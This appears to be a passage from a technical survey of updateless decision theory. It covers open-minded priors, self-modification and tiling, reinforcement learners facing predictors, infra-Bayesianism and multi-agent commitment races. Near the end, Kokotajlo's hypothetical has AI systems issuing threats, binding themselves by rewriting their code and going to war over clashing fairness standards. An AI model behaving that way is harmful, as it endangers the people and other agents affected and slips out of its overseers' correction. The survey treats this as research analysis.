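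One could reply that the prior should include this possibility too. An agent that suspects its prior is poor can give weight to environments in which it will know better later, and the best policy will then defer to its later judgement. In the discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto accepts that this helps, "But eventually your prior needs to end". He thinks it ends well before the agent knows enough to commit itself permanently to anything. The agent in the thousand-toss example reasons faultlessly about the coin, and it pays because its policy does not use its conclusion. This counts against another participant's view that clinging to old beliefs is a sign of faulty reasoning about evidence, which updatelessness ought to cure.

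Soto still shares the intuition behind policy selection, since an agent that only wants to maximize expected utility under a given prior should be updateless. His separate objection to updatelessness is that real priors are likely to be poor, and he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments. Agents with different priors may also adopt conflicting policies, and they can end up deciding while they know very little because they want to commit before others do.

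One commenter proposed that the agent update on everything it computes but on nothing it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still pay a mugger after an ordinary coin toss. But it would refuse to pay a mugger who uses a digit of π instead of a coin. The commenter was willing to accept this because such muggings are probably rare and the agent could sometimes make other arrangements, such as building a second agent that would pay.

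Soto doubted that the line is sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that no clean boundary separates truths of logic from truths about the world. A further comment defended the distinction on the grounds that unlimited computation would settle every question about digits but still leave an agent unsure how a coin fell. Soto's more practical worry was that the second agent's owner would have to decide to build it before doing the relevant thinking, when the owner's judgement was at its worst.

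### Revising the prior when new possibilities appear

Besides lacking evidence, an agent may never have thought of a possibility that matters, so its prior gives that possibility no probability. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), ask what an updateless agent should do when it first thinks of such a possibility. A "closed-minded" agent keeps its original policy. An "open-minded" agent works out what prior it should have had at the beginning, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then switches to the policy that is best under that prior among those consistent with what it has done so far.

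Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). A predictor moves first, and Alice responds after seeing its move. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. She knows that the predictor forecasts her policy perfectly and responds to it in its own interest. Her best policy is to dare whatever she sees, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve.

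But the predictor dares. It now occurs to Alice that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare regardless of what they forecast. Let p be the probability she should have given this from the start. Always daring was then worth −10p, while swerving when the predictor dares was worth −1, so an open-minded Alice swerves if p is above 1/10. For example, if she thinks p should have been 1/2, always daring was worth −5 and she swerves, whereas a closed-minded Alice still dares and crashes.

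Alice's revision differs from updating because she does not use the fact that the predictor dared as evidence about which kind it is. Suppose p should have been 5%. Daring was then worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so an open-minded Alice keeps to her plan to dare. A normal predictor would have swerved against that plan, so this one must be crazy, and she dares even though she can tell that they will crash. Open-mindedness protects her against having left a possibility out of her prior, but not against bad luck that the prior allowed for, as in Bomb.

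Revising her policy also makes Alice exploitable. If p is above 1/10, a normal predictor can foresee that daring will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. It therefore dares, and she gets −1 against an opponent that would have given way to a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues consider an agent that refuses to revise its policy whenever revising would let others exploit it like this. This agent always dares, which is worth −5 at equal weights, compared with −1 for the open-minded policy. They show that no approach can always be both best by the revised prior and immune to such exploitation, and they prefer the open-minded agent, even though it is sometimes exploited.

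This leaves the question of what prior Alice should have had. One popular rule for adding new possibilities keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. Macé and colleagues cite objections to it as a general rule, since thinking of a new possibility can be a reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) study whether reasoners who add hypotheses in this way still converge on the truth, which is a related question about belief alone. An open-minded agent might also have reasons to become closed-minded. Revising takes computation and might lead to beliefs the agent doesn't now endorse, and other agents may respond better to a fixed policy because it is easier to predict.

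Demski made the idea more precise in *Geometric UDT* (2025). He divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they reach no agreement, the agent follows the policy that updates on everything. Otherwise it follows the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, which is the Nash bargaining solution. This prevents a hypothesis from imposing large losses on the others just because it started with a high weight.

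The outcome depends on how the prior is divided. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, paying only loses money under the tails hypothesis, so it could not be part of an agreement between the two. If one hypothesis contains the whole fair toss, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under it. The proposal therefore needs a principled way to divide the prior, much as the earlier one needed a principled choice of f. Demski presents the proposal in terms of uncertainty about values, but believes that everything in *Geometric UDT* also applies to uncertainty about which prior is correct.

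### When an agent trusts its later self

Fixing a policy early is of little use if the agent later rewrites itself to do something else. In counterfactual mugging, a sophisticated agent knows before the toss that it will refuse to pay, and it plans accordingly. This makes it dynamically consistent, but Dai pointed out in the discussion of Soto's post that it would still turn itself into an agent that pays if it could. Demski and colleagues study when an agent would not want to change itself. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify it given the chance, and that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. This matters to them for AI safety because a system's safeguards do little good if the system would choose to remove them.

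Suppose that only outward behaviour affects utility, so nobody rewards or punishes the agent for rewiring itself. Then self-modification is never strictly better under UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the two are worth the same.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust anyone. They want results that respect the "Vingean principle", which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formulated in 2013. Under this principle, an agent should be able to trust a later self whose specific actions it cannot yet predict.

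UDT 1.0 is a better candidate because it chooses one action at a time. Suppose the agent could now do something that forces its later self to take action b in another situation. Under a fairness assumption, this is worth the same as behaving identically now while already being an agent that takes b there, so it cannot be worth more than the best pair of responses to the two situations. The agent does not know what its later self will choose, but it knows the procedure that self will use. If it also expects this procedure to find the best pair's response to the other situation, it gains nothing by forcing the choice.

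The theorem's conditions are demanding. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not trigger others. The agent must not face any of the coordination traps in which UDT 1.0 takes the $6 prize instead of the $10 one. It must also expect its later choice to be worth as much as the best available choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem evaluates both selves by the same prior, which need not be a good one, so an agent that trusts its later self in this sense may be trusting it to carry out a bad policy.

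Extending these results to agents with limited computing time brings back the problem that a logical inductor's early prices are poor. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to behave as if it had updated on its later conclusions, except where it has a specific reason not to. In the biased coin example, a good policy used the demonstration tosses when the predictor used them in its forecast and disregarded them otherwise.

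To choose a policy over its own later conclusions, the agent needs probabilities for what those conclusions might be. At any stage, though, the inductor prices only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all of a later stage's prices is far too long to be among them. Sam Eisenstat, who also found the Troll Bridge problem, has proposed a modification called Bayesian logical induction. It gives these very long statements probabilities that satisfy

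Pₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ_Q Pₙ₋₁(tomorrow's prices are Q) × Q(φ).

Today's price for a statement φ then equals the average of the prices it might have tomorrow, so the agent can treat each day's thinking as an ordinary observation and update on it. The equation alone doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. An agent could satisfy it by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and it would then have given no probability to any change that did happen. Demski and colleagues conclude that further constraints are needed and suggest some candidates, but it is still a conjecture that these would be enough for a version of UDT 1.0 that trusts its later self.

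## Learning a policy when the environment predicts it

In an ordinary environment, an agent that doubts its prior can learn what works by trial and error. It can try each action many times, record the average reward, and come to prefer the one with the highest average. This method can fail when rewards depend on the agent's policy, because an action's average reward then also reflects how likely the agent was to take that action at the time.

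### A repeated Newcomb problem

Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times. In each round it takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p but not how the agent's randomising will turn out, and fills the opaque box with the same probability p. One-boxing then earns 1,000,000p dollars on average and two-boxing earns 1,000,000p + 1,000. With p = 1/2, for instance, the averages are $500,000 and $501,000. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more at any fixed p, so an agent that shifts towards the action with the higher average will lower p. But the value of the policy is

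V(p) = p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

which rises with p, from $1,000 for an agent that always takes both boxes to $1,000,000 for one that always takes one.

The slope of V is 999,000, the sum of two effects. Raising p replaces two-boxing with one-boxing, which contributes −1,000, and makes the box full more often, which contributes +1,000,000. Comparing the two actions at a fixed p measures only the first effect. If the agent lowers p from 0.5 to 0.4, it gains $100 per round from taking both boxes more often and loses $100,000 because the box is full less often. The agent can see its income fall, but the average payoffs for both actions fall by the same amount, so comparing them still favours two-boxing.

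An agent that recorded an average for each policy would not have this problem. If it tried p = 0.2 for a thousand rounds and then p = 0.8 for another thousand, it would earn about $200,800 per round in the first thousand and $800,200 per round in the second, and it could conclude that a higher p is better. This is easy when a policy is a single number, but an agent with many possible observations has far too many policies to try.

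If the predictor forecast each individual action with 99% accuracy, one-boxing would have the higher average payoff, and ordinary trial and error would lead the agent to choose it.

### Where a learner can settle

Reinforcement learning methods train a program through rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what some standard methods learn when rewards depend on the policy. The researchers think such cases are common. For example, careful driving might work well for a self-driving car in a trial where it picks a style at random each day and other drivers can't tell which. Once those drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they may cut it off, making careful driving slower and less safe than in the trial. The researchers also think a predictor that knows the agent's probabilities is more realistic for AI than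 one that foresees each action, because someone who knows a program's source code may still know the odds when the program acts pseudo-randomly.

Their learners keep an estimate Q(a) of the reward from each action a. In a problem with only one situation, a learner that takes action a and receives reward r replaces Q(a) with (1 − α)Q(a) + αr, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. An "ε-greedy" learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. A "softmax" learner takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ). As the temperature τ falls, the learner concentrates on the actions with the highest estimates.

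A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it ever takes is best on the assumption that the agent follows that policy. Aumann and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the absent-minded driver. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a learner converges to is ratifiable if the learner eventually takes only the actions it estimates to be best and its estimates become accurate for that policy. Suppose the learner converged to a policy that kept taking an action even though another was better under that policy. Its estimates would eventually reflect the difference and it would stop taking the worse action, so it could not have converged to that policy.

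They also use a fixed-point theorem to show that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, though it may not be a good one. In the coordination game in the table below, the agent gets 2 if it and an opponent with the same policy both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent again uses the agent's probabilities, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss.

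| Problem | Ratifiable policies | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Newcomb | Always two-box ($1,000) | Always one-box ($1,000,000) |
| Coordination game | Always A (2), always B (1), or A with probability 1/3 (2/3) | Always A (2) |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Each action with probability 1/3 (−3) | Any one action every time (0) |

In the last game, an agent that always plays rock always draws. But paper would then beat the opponent, so always playing rock is not ratifiable.

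The theorem requires accurate estimates even for actions that the agent has stopped taking, which normally means that it must never stop exploring. Without such estimates, Bell and colleagues can prove only that all the actions the agent keeps taking are equally good under the limiting policy. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, so an agent that stopped exploring while it was one-boxing could go on one-boxing forever. The best policy can violate even the weaker condition. Suppose the reward for action 1 is always 1 higher than for action 2, but both rewards are reduced by 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of action 1. The best p is 0.505, but a learner would notice that action 1 is better and keep increasing p beyond that value.

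### Learners that never settle

A learner may never converge on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which city a man will choose and goes there. Suppose Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner can never follow this policy because it always favours one action.

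Softmax learners often do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version where surviving is worth 10, dying in Damascus 0 and dying in Aleppo 5. If x is the probability of going to Aleppo, the expected reward is 20x − 15x². This is five times the absent-minded driver's payoff, so the best x is again 2/3, and here that policy is also the only ratifiable one. The temperature after n rounds was n⁻ᵏ, so a larger k made it fall faster. The researchers ran 20,000 simulations for each of a range of values of k, and 510,000 for each of several values between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as successful if the estimated value of going to Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. (Always going to Aleppo is worth 5, and the best policy about 6.7.) The learners reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the curve of success rates had a kink at k = 0.5.

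Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action "Repellor Problem" whose only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time. A softmax learner near this policy tends to move away from it, and they prove that its policy almost surely never converges. They suspect the same of loss-averse rock-paper-scissors but could not prove it. In that game, an agent that mostly plays rock learns that paper is better, and once it mostly plays paper, it learns that scissors is better. In five simulated runs, ε-greedy learners with ε = 0.01 kept changing their favourite action, and each cycle took longer than the last. Softmax learners also seemed unlikely to settle in five runs.

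The share of rounds in which the agent takes each action may converge even if the policy never does. Suppose the learner's exploration fades out and it otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Bell and colleagues prove that if the shares converge, all actions whose shares stay above zero in the limit must be equally good when the agent always takes them. In repeated Newcomb, always one-boxing and always two-boxing differ greatly in value, so if the shares converge, one action's share must converge to 100%.

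This action could be one-boxing. Suppose an agent keeps a running average of the rewards from each action, takes the action with the higher average 99% of the time, and takes the other action 1% of the time. While it mostly one-boxes, the box is nearly always full, so the average for two-boxing gradually rises above the average for one-boxing. The agent then switches to mostly two-boxing, and the predictor nearly always leaves the box empty. One empty box lowers the two-boxing average by about as much as a thousand earlier trials raised it, and the agent goes back to mostly one-boxing. It never converges to one-boxing, but it one-boxes in about 99% of rounds. So the convergence theorem does not imply that every simple learner ends up with $1,000 a round. This agent does well because its averages mix rewards from periods when it had different policies, which would be a flaw in an ordinary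 environment.

Bell and colleagues leave other types of learner to later work, including policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The standard version would not solve repeated Newcomb. It estimates the slope of V from the rewards that followed each action under the current policy, so its average estimate is −1,000, which leaves out the +1,000,000. They also mention a more promising approach, training a network to predict expected reward from a description of the whole policy, but note that nobody had yet shown how practical this would be.

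### Why no learner does well everywhere

To ask what any learner could achieve, we need a general definition. A policy-dependent environment can be written as a function e that takes a policy π and a history h of observations and returns a probability for each possible next observation. The probability of the complete history o₁, …, oₙ is then

P(o₁, …, oₙ | π) = e(o₁ | π) × e(o₂ | π, o₁) × … × e(oₙ | π, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁),

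and the value of π is the average utility of complete histories, weighted by these probabilities. In an ordinary environment, the next observation can depend only on earlier observations and the actions the agent has actually taken. Here it can depend on everything in π, including responses to observations that never occur.

No learner can do well in all of these environments. Suppose there are N possible policies and, for each policy σ, an environment in which σ earns 1 and every other policy earns 0. A learner is also a policy, because its learning method and exploration together determine what it would do after any history. A deterministic learner therefore earns 1 in a single environment and 0 in the rest. Randomising hardly helps, because the learner's probabilities of having each policy add up to 1, so at least one policy has a probability of no more than 1/N. With two actions, two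 observations and three steps, N is 128, so no learner can guarantee an expected reward above 1/128 in all of these environments.

The agent can't try one policy and then another, because the environment evaluates the agent's behaviour over its whole lifetime, including any experiments. If the environment evaluated each three-step episode separately, the agent could try all 128 policies in turn. With ten steps per episode, there would be far too many policies to try.

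Ordinary environments can also be impossible to learn. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments. In one, going left on the first move leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever. In the other, the directions are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot find out before it has to choose. If it gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, it should go right, but it still has a 40% chance of ending up in hell. Learning theorists call a set of environments *learnable* if some method does almost as well in each of them as an agent that knew the environment from the start, provided the distant future counts for enough. They usually assume there are no traps, which rules out pairs like this one. In a policy-dependent environment, an agent can fall into a trap merely because of what it would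 have done in a different situation.

A prior doesn't remove this difficulty. An agent that selects policies can always find one that is best under its prior, but if the prior includes all of these environments, the best policy will still do badly in most of them. To guarantee better performance, a designer has to assume something about which environments the agent will meet.

### Limiting what the environment can demand

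UDT 1.01 relies on the assumption that environments are locally affine, which also rules out environments that demand one exact policy.

To see why, suppose the agent has two actions in each situation, and let πᵢ be its probability of taking the second action in situation i. In a locally affine environment, the chance of a particular observation at some point in the history is

c + m₁π₁ + m₂π₂ + …,

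where mᵢ is the influence of situation i and stays the same whatever the rest of the policy is. The chance has to lie between 0 and 1 for every policy. It is highest if πᵢ = 1 wherever mᵢ is positive and πᵢ = 0 elsewhere, and lowest if the agent does the reverse. The difference between the two is the sum of all the influences, ignoring their signs, so that sum can be at most 1. At most ten situations, for example, can each change the hitchhiker's chance of a lift by ten percentage points. In an environment that rewards only one exact policy, every single departure from that policy changes the chance of the reward by a full 100 points, so the total influence would equal the number of situations.

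This bound limits how much an agent would have to sacrifice to influence one earlier event. Suppose the agent prioritizes that event whenever its influence on the event exceeds the probability of its present situation. The expected number of times it does so is the sum of those situations' probabilities, which is smaller than the sum of its influences in them and therefore less than 1. An agent in a very unlikely history might still prioritize the event repeatedly. The bound doesn't apply if the environment is only approximately affine near the agent's current policy, because the approximation can give other policies "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

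The agent still has to learn what influences what. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) distinguishes "plannable" observations, for which the agent can choose a response in advance, from "unplanned" ones, for which it can't or hasn't chosen one. A self-driving car can plan for a red light, but it must first estimate how other drivers would react, and those estimates also affect what it does. Planning for the estimates too would require many more plans, as well as further estimates of how good those plans were. Diffractor concludes that the agent has to update on some things to learn how to be updateless about others.

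UDT 1.01 therefore treats the agent's observations of its surroundings as plannable and its own estimates as unplanned. The main result is that, whatever method the agent currently uses after a plannable observation, mixing in a little UDT 1.01 is at least as good as mixing in the same amount of any other method. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the method adds up four terms: effects on the future, effects on the past through predictors, effects on other branches, and a correction for mistakes that an earlier self would have expected the agent to make. The last three terms depend on influence, so an agent that thinks predictors are rare can limit how much it sacrifices for them.

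The result guarantees only that no small change of method would do better, and Diffractor describes its assumptions as worryingly strong. The result also assumes that the agent already has suitable estimates. Diffractor tried to get these estimates from a logical inductor but found that the inductor could not be used as is.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor, takes another approach. Standard guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. When learners predict one another, this assumption becomes the "grain of truth" condition. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent thinking about how to improve itself can't satisfy the assumption, because it can't have a perfect model of itself.

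In the simplest case, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set. For example, the agent might believe only that a coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 70%. A bet that pays $1 on heads is then worth 40 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails is worth 30 cents. If the chance of heads is in that range, the agent's expected winnings are at least as high as it calculated.

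Applying worst-case reasoning directly to Newcomb's problem leads to two-boxing. If the agent doesn't know whether the box is full, one-boxing could yield nothing, while two-boxing yields at least $1,000. To represent an accurate predictor, the theory uses one environment for each possible forecast and gives the agent an infinite reward, called "Nirvana", if it ever departs from the forecast.

| Agent's policy | Forecast: one-boxing (full box) | Forecast: two-boxing (empty box) | Worst case |
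|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Infinite reward | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Infinite reward | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent therefore takes one box. The infinite reward only ensures that a wrong forecast is never the worst case, and the agent doesn't expect to receive it. The worst case is then the environment whose forecast matches the agent's policy, as the original problem requires.

Counterfactual mugging works the same way. If the predictor expects the agent to pay, a paying policy is worth $4,950. If the predictor expects a refusal, an agent with a paying policy has an even chance of seeing tails, paying, and so receiving the infinite reward. The agent therefore pays, because the worst case for paying is $4,950 and the worst case for refusing is getting nothing, which happens when the predictor expects the refusal.

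An evidential agent that assigned zero probability to wrong forecasts would also one-box, but it would refuse to pay after seeing tails. The infra-Bayesian agent still pays because its update rule accounts for what its policy would have earned after other observations. Kosoy and Diffractor prove that this makes the agent dynamically consistent. To update this way, the agent needs to know what its policy would do in the branches that did not occur.

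Another theorem shows that any set of policy-dependent environments that meets a continuity condition can be turned into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. If the set contains only one environment, this is policy selection. The continuity condition requires that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect now. In repeated Newcomb, it allows a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will one-box for the next hundred rounds, but rules out one that fills it only if the agent will one-box forever.

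### When a wrong forecast can't be exposed

The device fails if a wrong forecast keeps the agent out of the only situation where the agent could prove it wrong. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (available by December 2025) shows this for the version of transparent Newcomb where a perfect predictor fills the large box only if it forecasts that the agent would take just that box after seeing it full.

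This work uses a newer form of the theory with no infinite reward. Losses range from 0 to 1, and the agent considers the highest expected loss. When the agent departs from the forecast, the model treats this as a contradiction and removes that branch's probability without reassigning it. The missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so it has the same effect as the best possible result. This still leads the agent to take one box in ordinary Newcomb, pay in counterfactual mugging and refuse in XOR blackmail. In transparent Newcomb, the values in dollars are:

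| If full | If empty | Actual payoff | Worst case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $0 | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

For the agent in the second row, the model allows a false forecast that it would take both boxes if it saw the large one full. The large box is then empty, the agent takes both, and nothing it does contradicts the forecast. The model therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer its policy to always taking both boxes, even though its policy actually earns $999,000 more.

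The problem here fails a condition called *pseudocausality*, which requires every suboptimal policy to differ from each optimal policy after some event that has positive probability under the suboptimal policy. In transparent Newcomb, the policies in the second and fourth rows differ only in what the agent does when the box is full, and an agent that always takes both boxes never sees a full one. XOR blackmail meets the condition. If the predictor wrongly expects the owner to pay, it is more likely to send the letter, and the owner can prove it wrong by refusing. With a perfect predictor, the device works when a disadvantageous response prevents a bad situation, but it can fail when such a response is needed to bring about a good one, as in Parfit's hitchhiker.

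A predictor that sometimes makes mistakes solves the problem. Suppose it fills the large box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to take both. In the version with infinite reward, a 1% chance of exposing a false forecast is enough to rule that forecast out as the worst case. In the newer version, the game must also be repeated. Over one round, both policies that take both boxes when the large one is empty have a worst-case loss of about 0.99. Over 100 rounds, the agent that would take only the large box when it is full is likely to see it full at least once, and its worst-case average loss falls to about 0.37, while the loss of the agent that always takes both stays at 0.99. With enough rounds, the first agent's loss approaches what it would be with correct forecasts.

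For pseudocausal problems, *Formalizing Newcombian problems* proves that the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest loss in the real problem as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Policies that are best in the model also become best in the real problem. So if an agent has the right model among its hypotheses and learns to do nearly as well as that model allows, it must learn to one-box in repeated Newcomb. The original theory also handles perfect predictors by giving the agent an infinitely small chance of exposing a false forecast, which is still enough to rule the forecast out when the reward is infinite.

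These results assume that the agent already has a hypothesis with the right predictor in it. They don't show that an agent with a broad set of hypotheses would learn about an unfamiliar predictor in a reasonable time. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why not just combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory, since the decision problems alone don't seem to require anything new. The reply was that infra-Bayesianism's main advantage comes when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses.

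*Formalizing Newcombian problems* describes its theory as an approximation to FDT that is precise enough to run as code. That precision is an advantage over FDT, which relies on logical counterfactuals that nobody has fully defined. But each state in the model contains a complete policy for one episode, so the number of states grows at least as fast as the number of policies. The model is practical for Newcomb's problem, which has two policies, but not for an agent that makes ten observations per episode, unless someone finds a shorter description. The original theory also assumes that the agent remembers its whole history, so it doesn't cover the absent-minded driver problem.

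## Agents that choose policies while predicting each other

The predictors in earlier examples follow fixed rules, so an agent can work out how a predictor would respond to each policy and choose the policy with the best result. If the predictor is another agent choosing its policy in the same way, neither agent can rely on the other following a fixed rule.

### Two drivers with the same plan

Suppose two drivers play Chicken, the game that Alice played against a predictor. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one dares, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both dare, they crash and get −10 each.

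If the opponent works out a driver's policy and gives the best response to it, as Alice expected the predictor to do, a driver who always dares earns 1 and a driver who always swerves earns −1.

Other opponents may have committed themselves to daring whatever the driver does. Let q be the prior probability of an opponent who gives the best response, and 1 − q the probability of a committed darer. Always daring is worth

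q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10,

and always swerving is worth −1 against either kind. Daring is the better of the two if q is above 9/11, or about 82%. A driver with q = 0.9 values daring at −0.1 and therefore dares. If the opponent has the same prior and reasons in the same way, the opponent dares too, and they crash.

The arithmetic is right, but the prior leaves out opponents who choose policies the way the driver does. Including them may not help. Suppose the other 10% of opponents are exact copies who do whatever the driver does. Daring is still worth −0.1. Swerving improves from −1 to −0.9 because two copies who swerve lose nothing. Daring still looks better. Replacing all the committed darers with copies only raises the threshold for daring from 9/11 to 5/6.

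A driver who could recognise committed darers could swerve for them and dare against everyone else. With q = 0.9 and no copies, this would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But opponents who would otherwise have to swerve would then gain by committing to dare.

### The wish to decide first

Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, argues that crashes like this reveal a general weakness of updateless decision theory. An agent that selects policies has an advantage over agents that update, because those agents learn its policy and adjust to it. It can bully them in games like Chicken and refuse to give in when they try to bully it. In effect it decides before they do, because their reasoning takes its choice as given; the order in time matters little. Two such agents can't both decide first, so each has to choose without seeing the other's choice. Demski compares this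 to writing decisions on slips of paper with "no peeking".

Agents that update may also have to choose at the same moment, but they can use what they have learned about each other. An updateless agent's policy can respond to experience too, but the agent must choose those responses before it has any experience.

Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves. In the third, each driver dares with probability 1/10, independently of the other, and gets −0.1 on average. The drivers can't work out from the payoffs alone which of these to expect. In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn by playing the game many times, or imagining doing so, and responding to how the other has played so far.

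Learning can settle which driver gives way if something makes their histories differ. If one driver happens to dare while the other swerves, each expects the other to do the same again, so they continue that way. But two drivers who start with the same choice may keep choosing the same thing. Suppose both dare in the first round, and after that each dares only if the other has dared in less than a tenth of past rounds. They both swerve until the twelfth round, when they crash again, and then they crash every ten rounds. Each dares about a tenth of the time, as in the third equilibrium, but they always dare together, so they lose an average of 1 per round instead of that equilibrium's 0.1.

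Repetition also creates new equilibria. Demski cites the Folk Theorem, a result in game theory about what patient players can sustain in a repeated game. In Chicken, a driver can always limit its losses to 1 per round by swerving. Two patient drivers could therefore get stuck in a pattern where they crash in nine rounds out of every hundred and swerve in the rest. Each loses 0.9 per round on average, but if either departs from the pattern, the other can punish it by daring forever, and it then loses 1 per round. Repeated play makes cooperation possible in many games where a single round would rule it out, but the players still have to avoid the bad equilibria.

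The two agents may also have different priors. One agent acting in several situations can reasonably assume that it has the same prior in all of them, which is how copies using UDT 1.1 agree on a winning map in the two-copies game. Separate agents have similar beliefs mainly because they have learned about the same world. If each goes back to what it believed before learning anything, there is no reason to expect those beliefs to match. Demski makes the same objection to moral theories in which people agree on principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", since people who know nothing can't tell whether they are all behind the same veil.

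Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about ordinary coin tosses, and suggests that an agent might learn when to be updateless instead of starting out that way. Some readers concluded, more pessimistically, that no strategy is best in every game with several players. If a game has several equilibria, the best strategy depends on which one the opponent is aiming for. Another commenter replied that this argument takes too much for granted, because using Nash equilibria means assuming that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in.

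### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what can happen when agents try to decide first. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents make threats whenever the victim will probably give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once.

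The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing a little sooner than the others. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing a single action, yet the agents have less time to do it and have to choose in a simple way so that others can predict the result.

Commitments can clash even if both agents only want to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. Years later they meet and go to war.

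The two standards can conflict. Suppose agent A can get x and agent B can get y, where y is at most 10 and 2x + y is at most 20. If they don't agree, both get nothing. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives A 5 and B 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Each could get at most 10, so both receive two thirds of that, about 6.7. If A has committed to the second standard and B to the first, A demands 6.7 and B demands 10. They can't both have what they demand, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

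Kokotajlo answers several objections. One is that capable agents would see the disaster coming. He replies that the pressure to commit early makes them commit before they have thought enough to see it. Another is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that AI systems might find it easier to bind themselves, by changing their code, and that a reputation may protect them less. A third is that a system that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments and be too incompetent to do harm. He hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. He presents the problem as a possibility and isn't certain that it is a big one.

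### Policies that respond to other policies

A commitment can depend on what the other agent has committed to. Suppose each driver in Chicken submits a computer program that can read the other driver's program before choosing. A driver could submit "swerve if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise dare". If both submit it, they both swerve and get 0. If one driver submits a different program, the other dares and the first gets −1 at best, so neither has a reason to change. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of arrangement a "program equilibrium" in 2004.

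This program is fragile, because two drivers with the same intention will crash if one has added a blank line to the code. It also does not determine which equilibrium the drivers reach. "Always dare" and "always swerve" are also in equilibrium with each other, and each driver would prefer to be the one who submits "always dare".

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, however its code is written. But two programs that simulate each other may never finish, and conditional commitments can contradict each other. If one driver commits to doing the same as the other, and the second commits to doing the opposite of the first, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

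Agents can avoid the endless simulation by using proofs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates, and otherwise defects. If there were a proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other, each would find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be true. By Löb's theorem, which caused the trouble in Troll Bridge, such a proof exists, so the two FairBots cooperate even if their code isn't identical.

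Demski argues that even this involves a kind of learning. One can calculate what FairBot does in a series of rounds, treating a statement as provable if it was true in every earlier round. In the first round nothing contradicts cooperation, so FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating until the other program defects once, then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy Grim Trigger. It is also an example of the devastating commitments that worry Kokotajlo.

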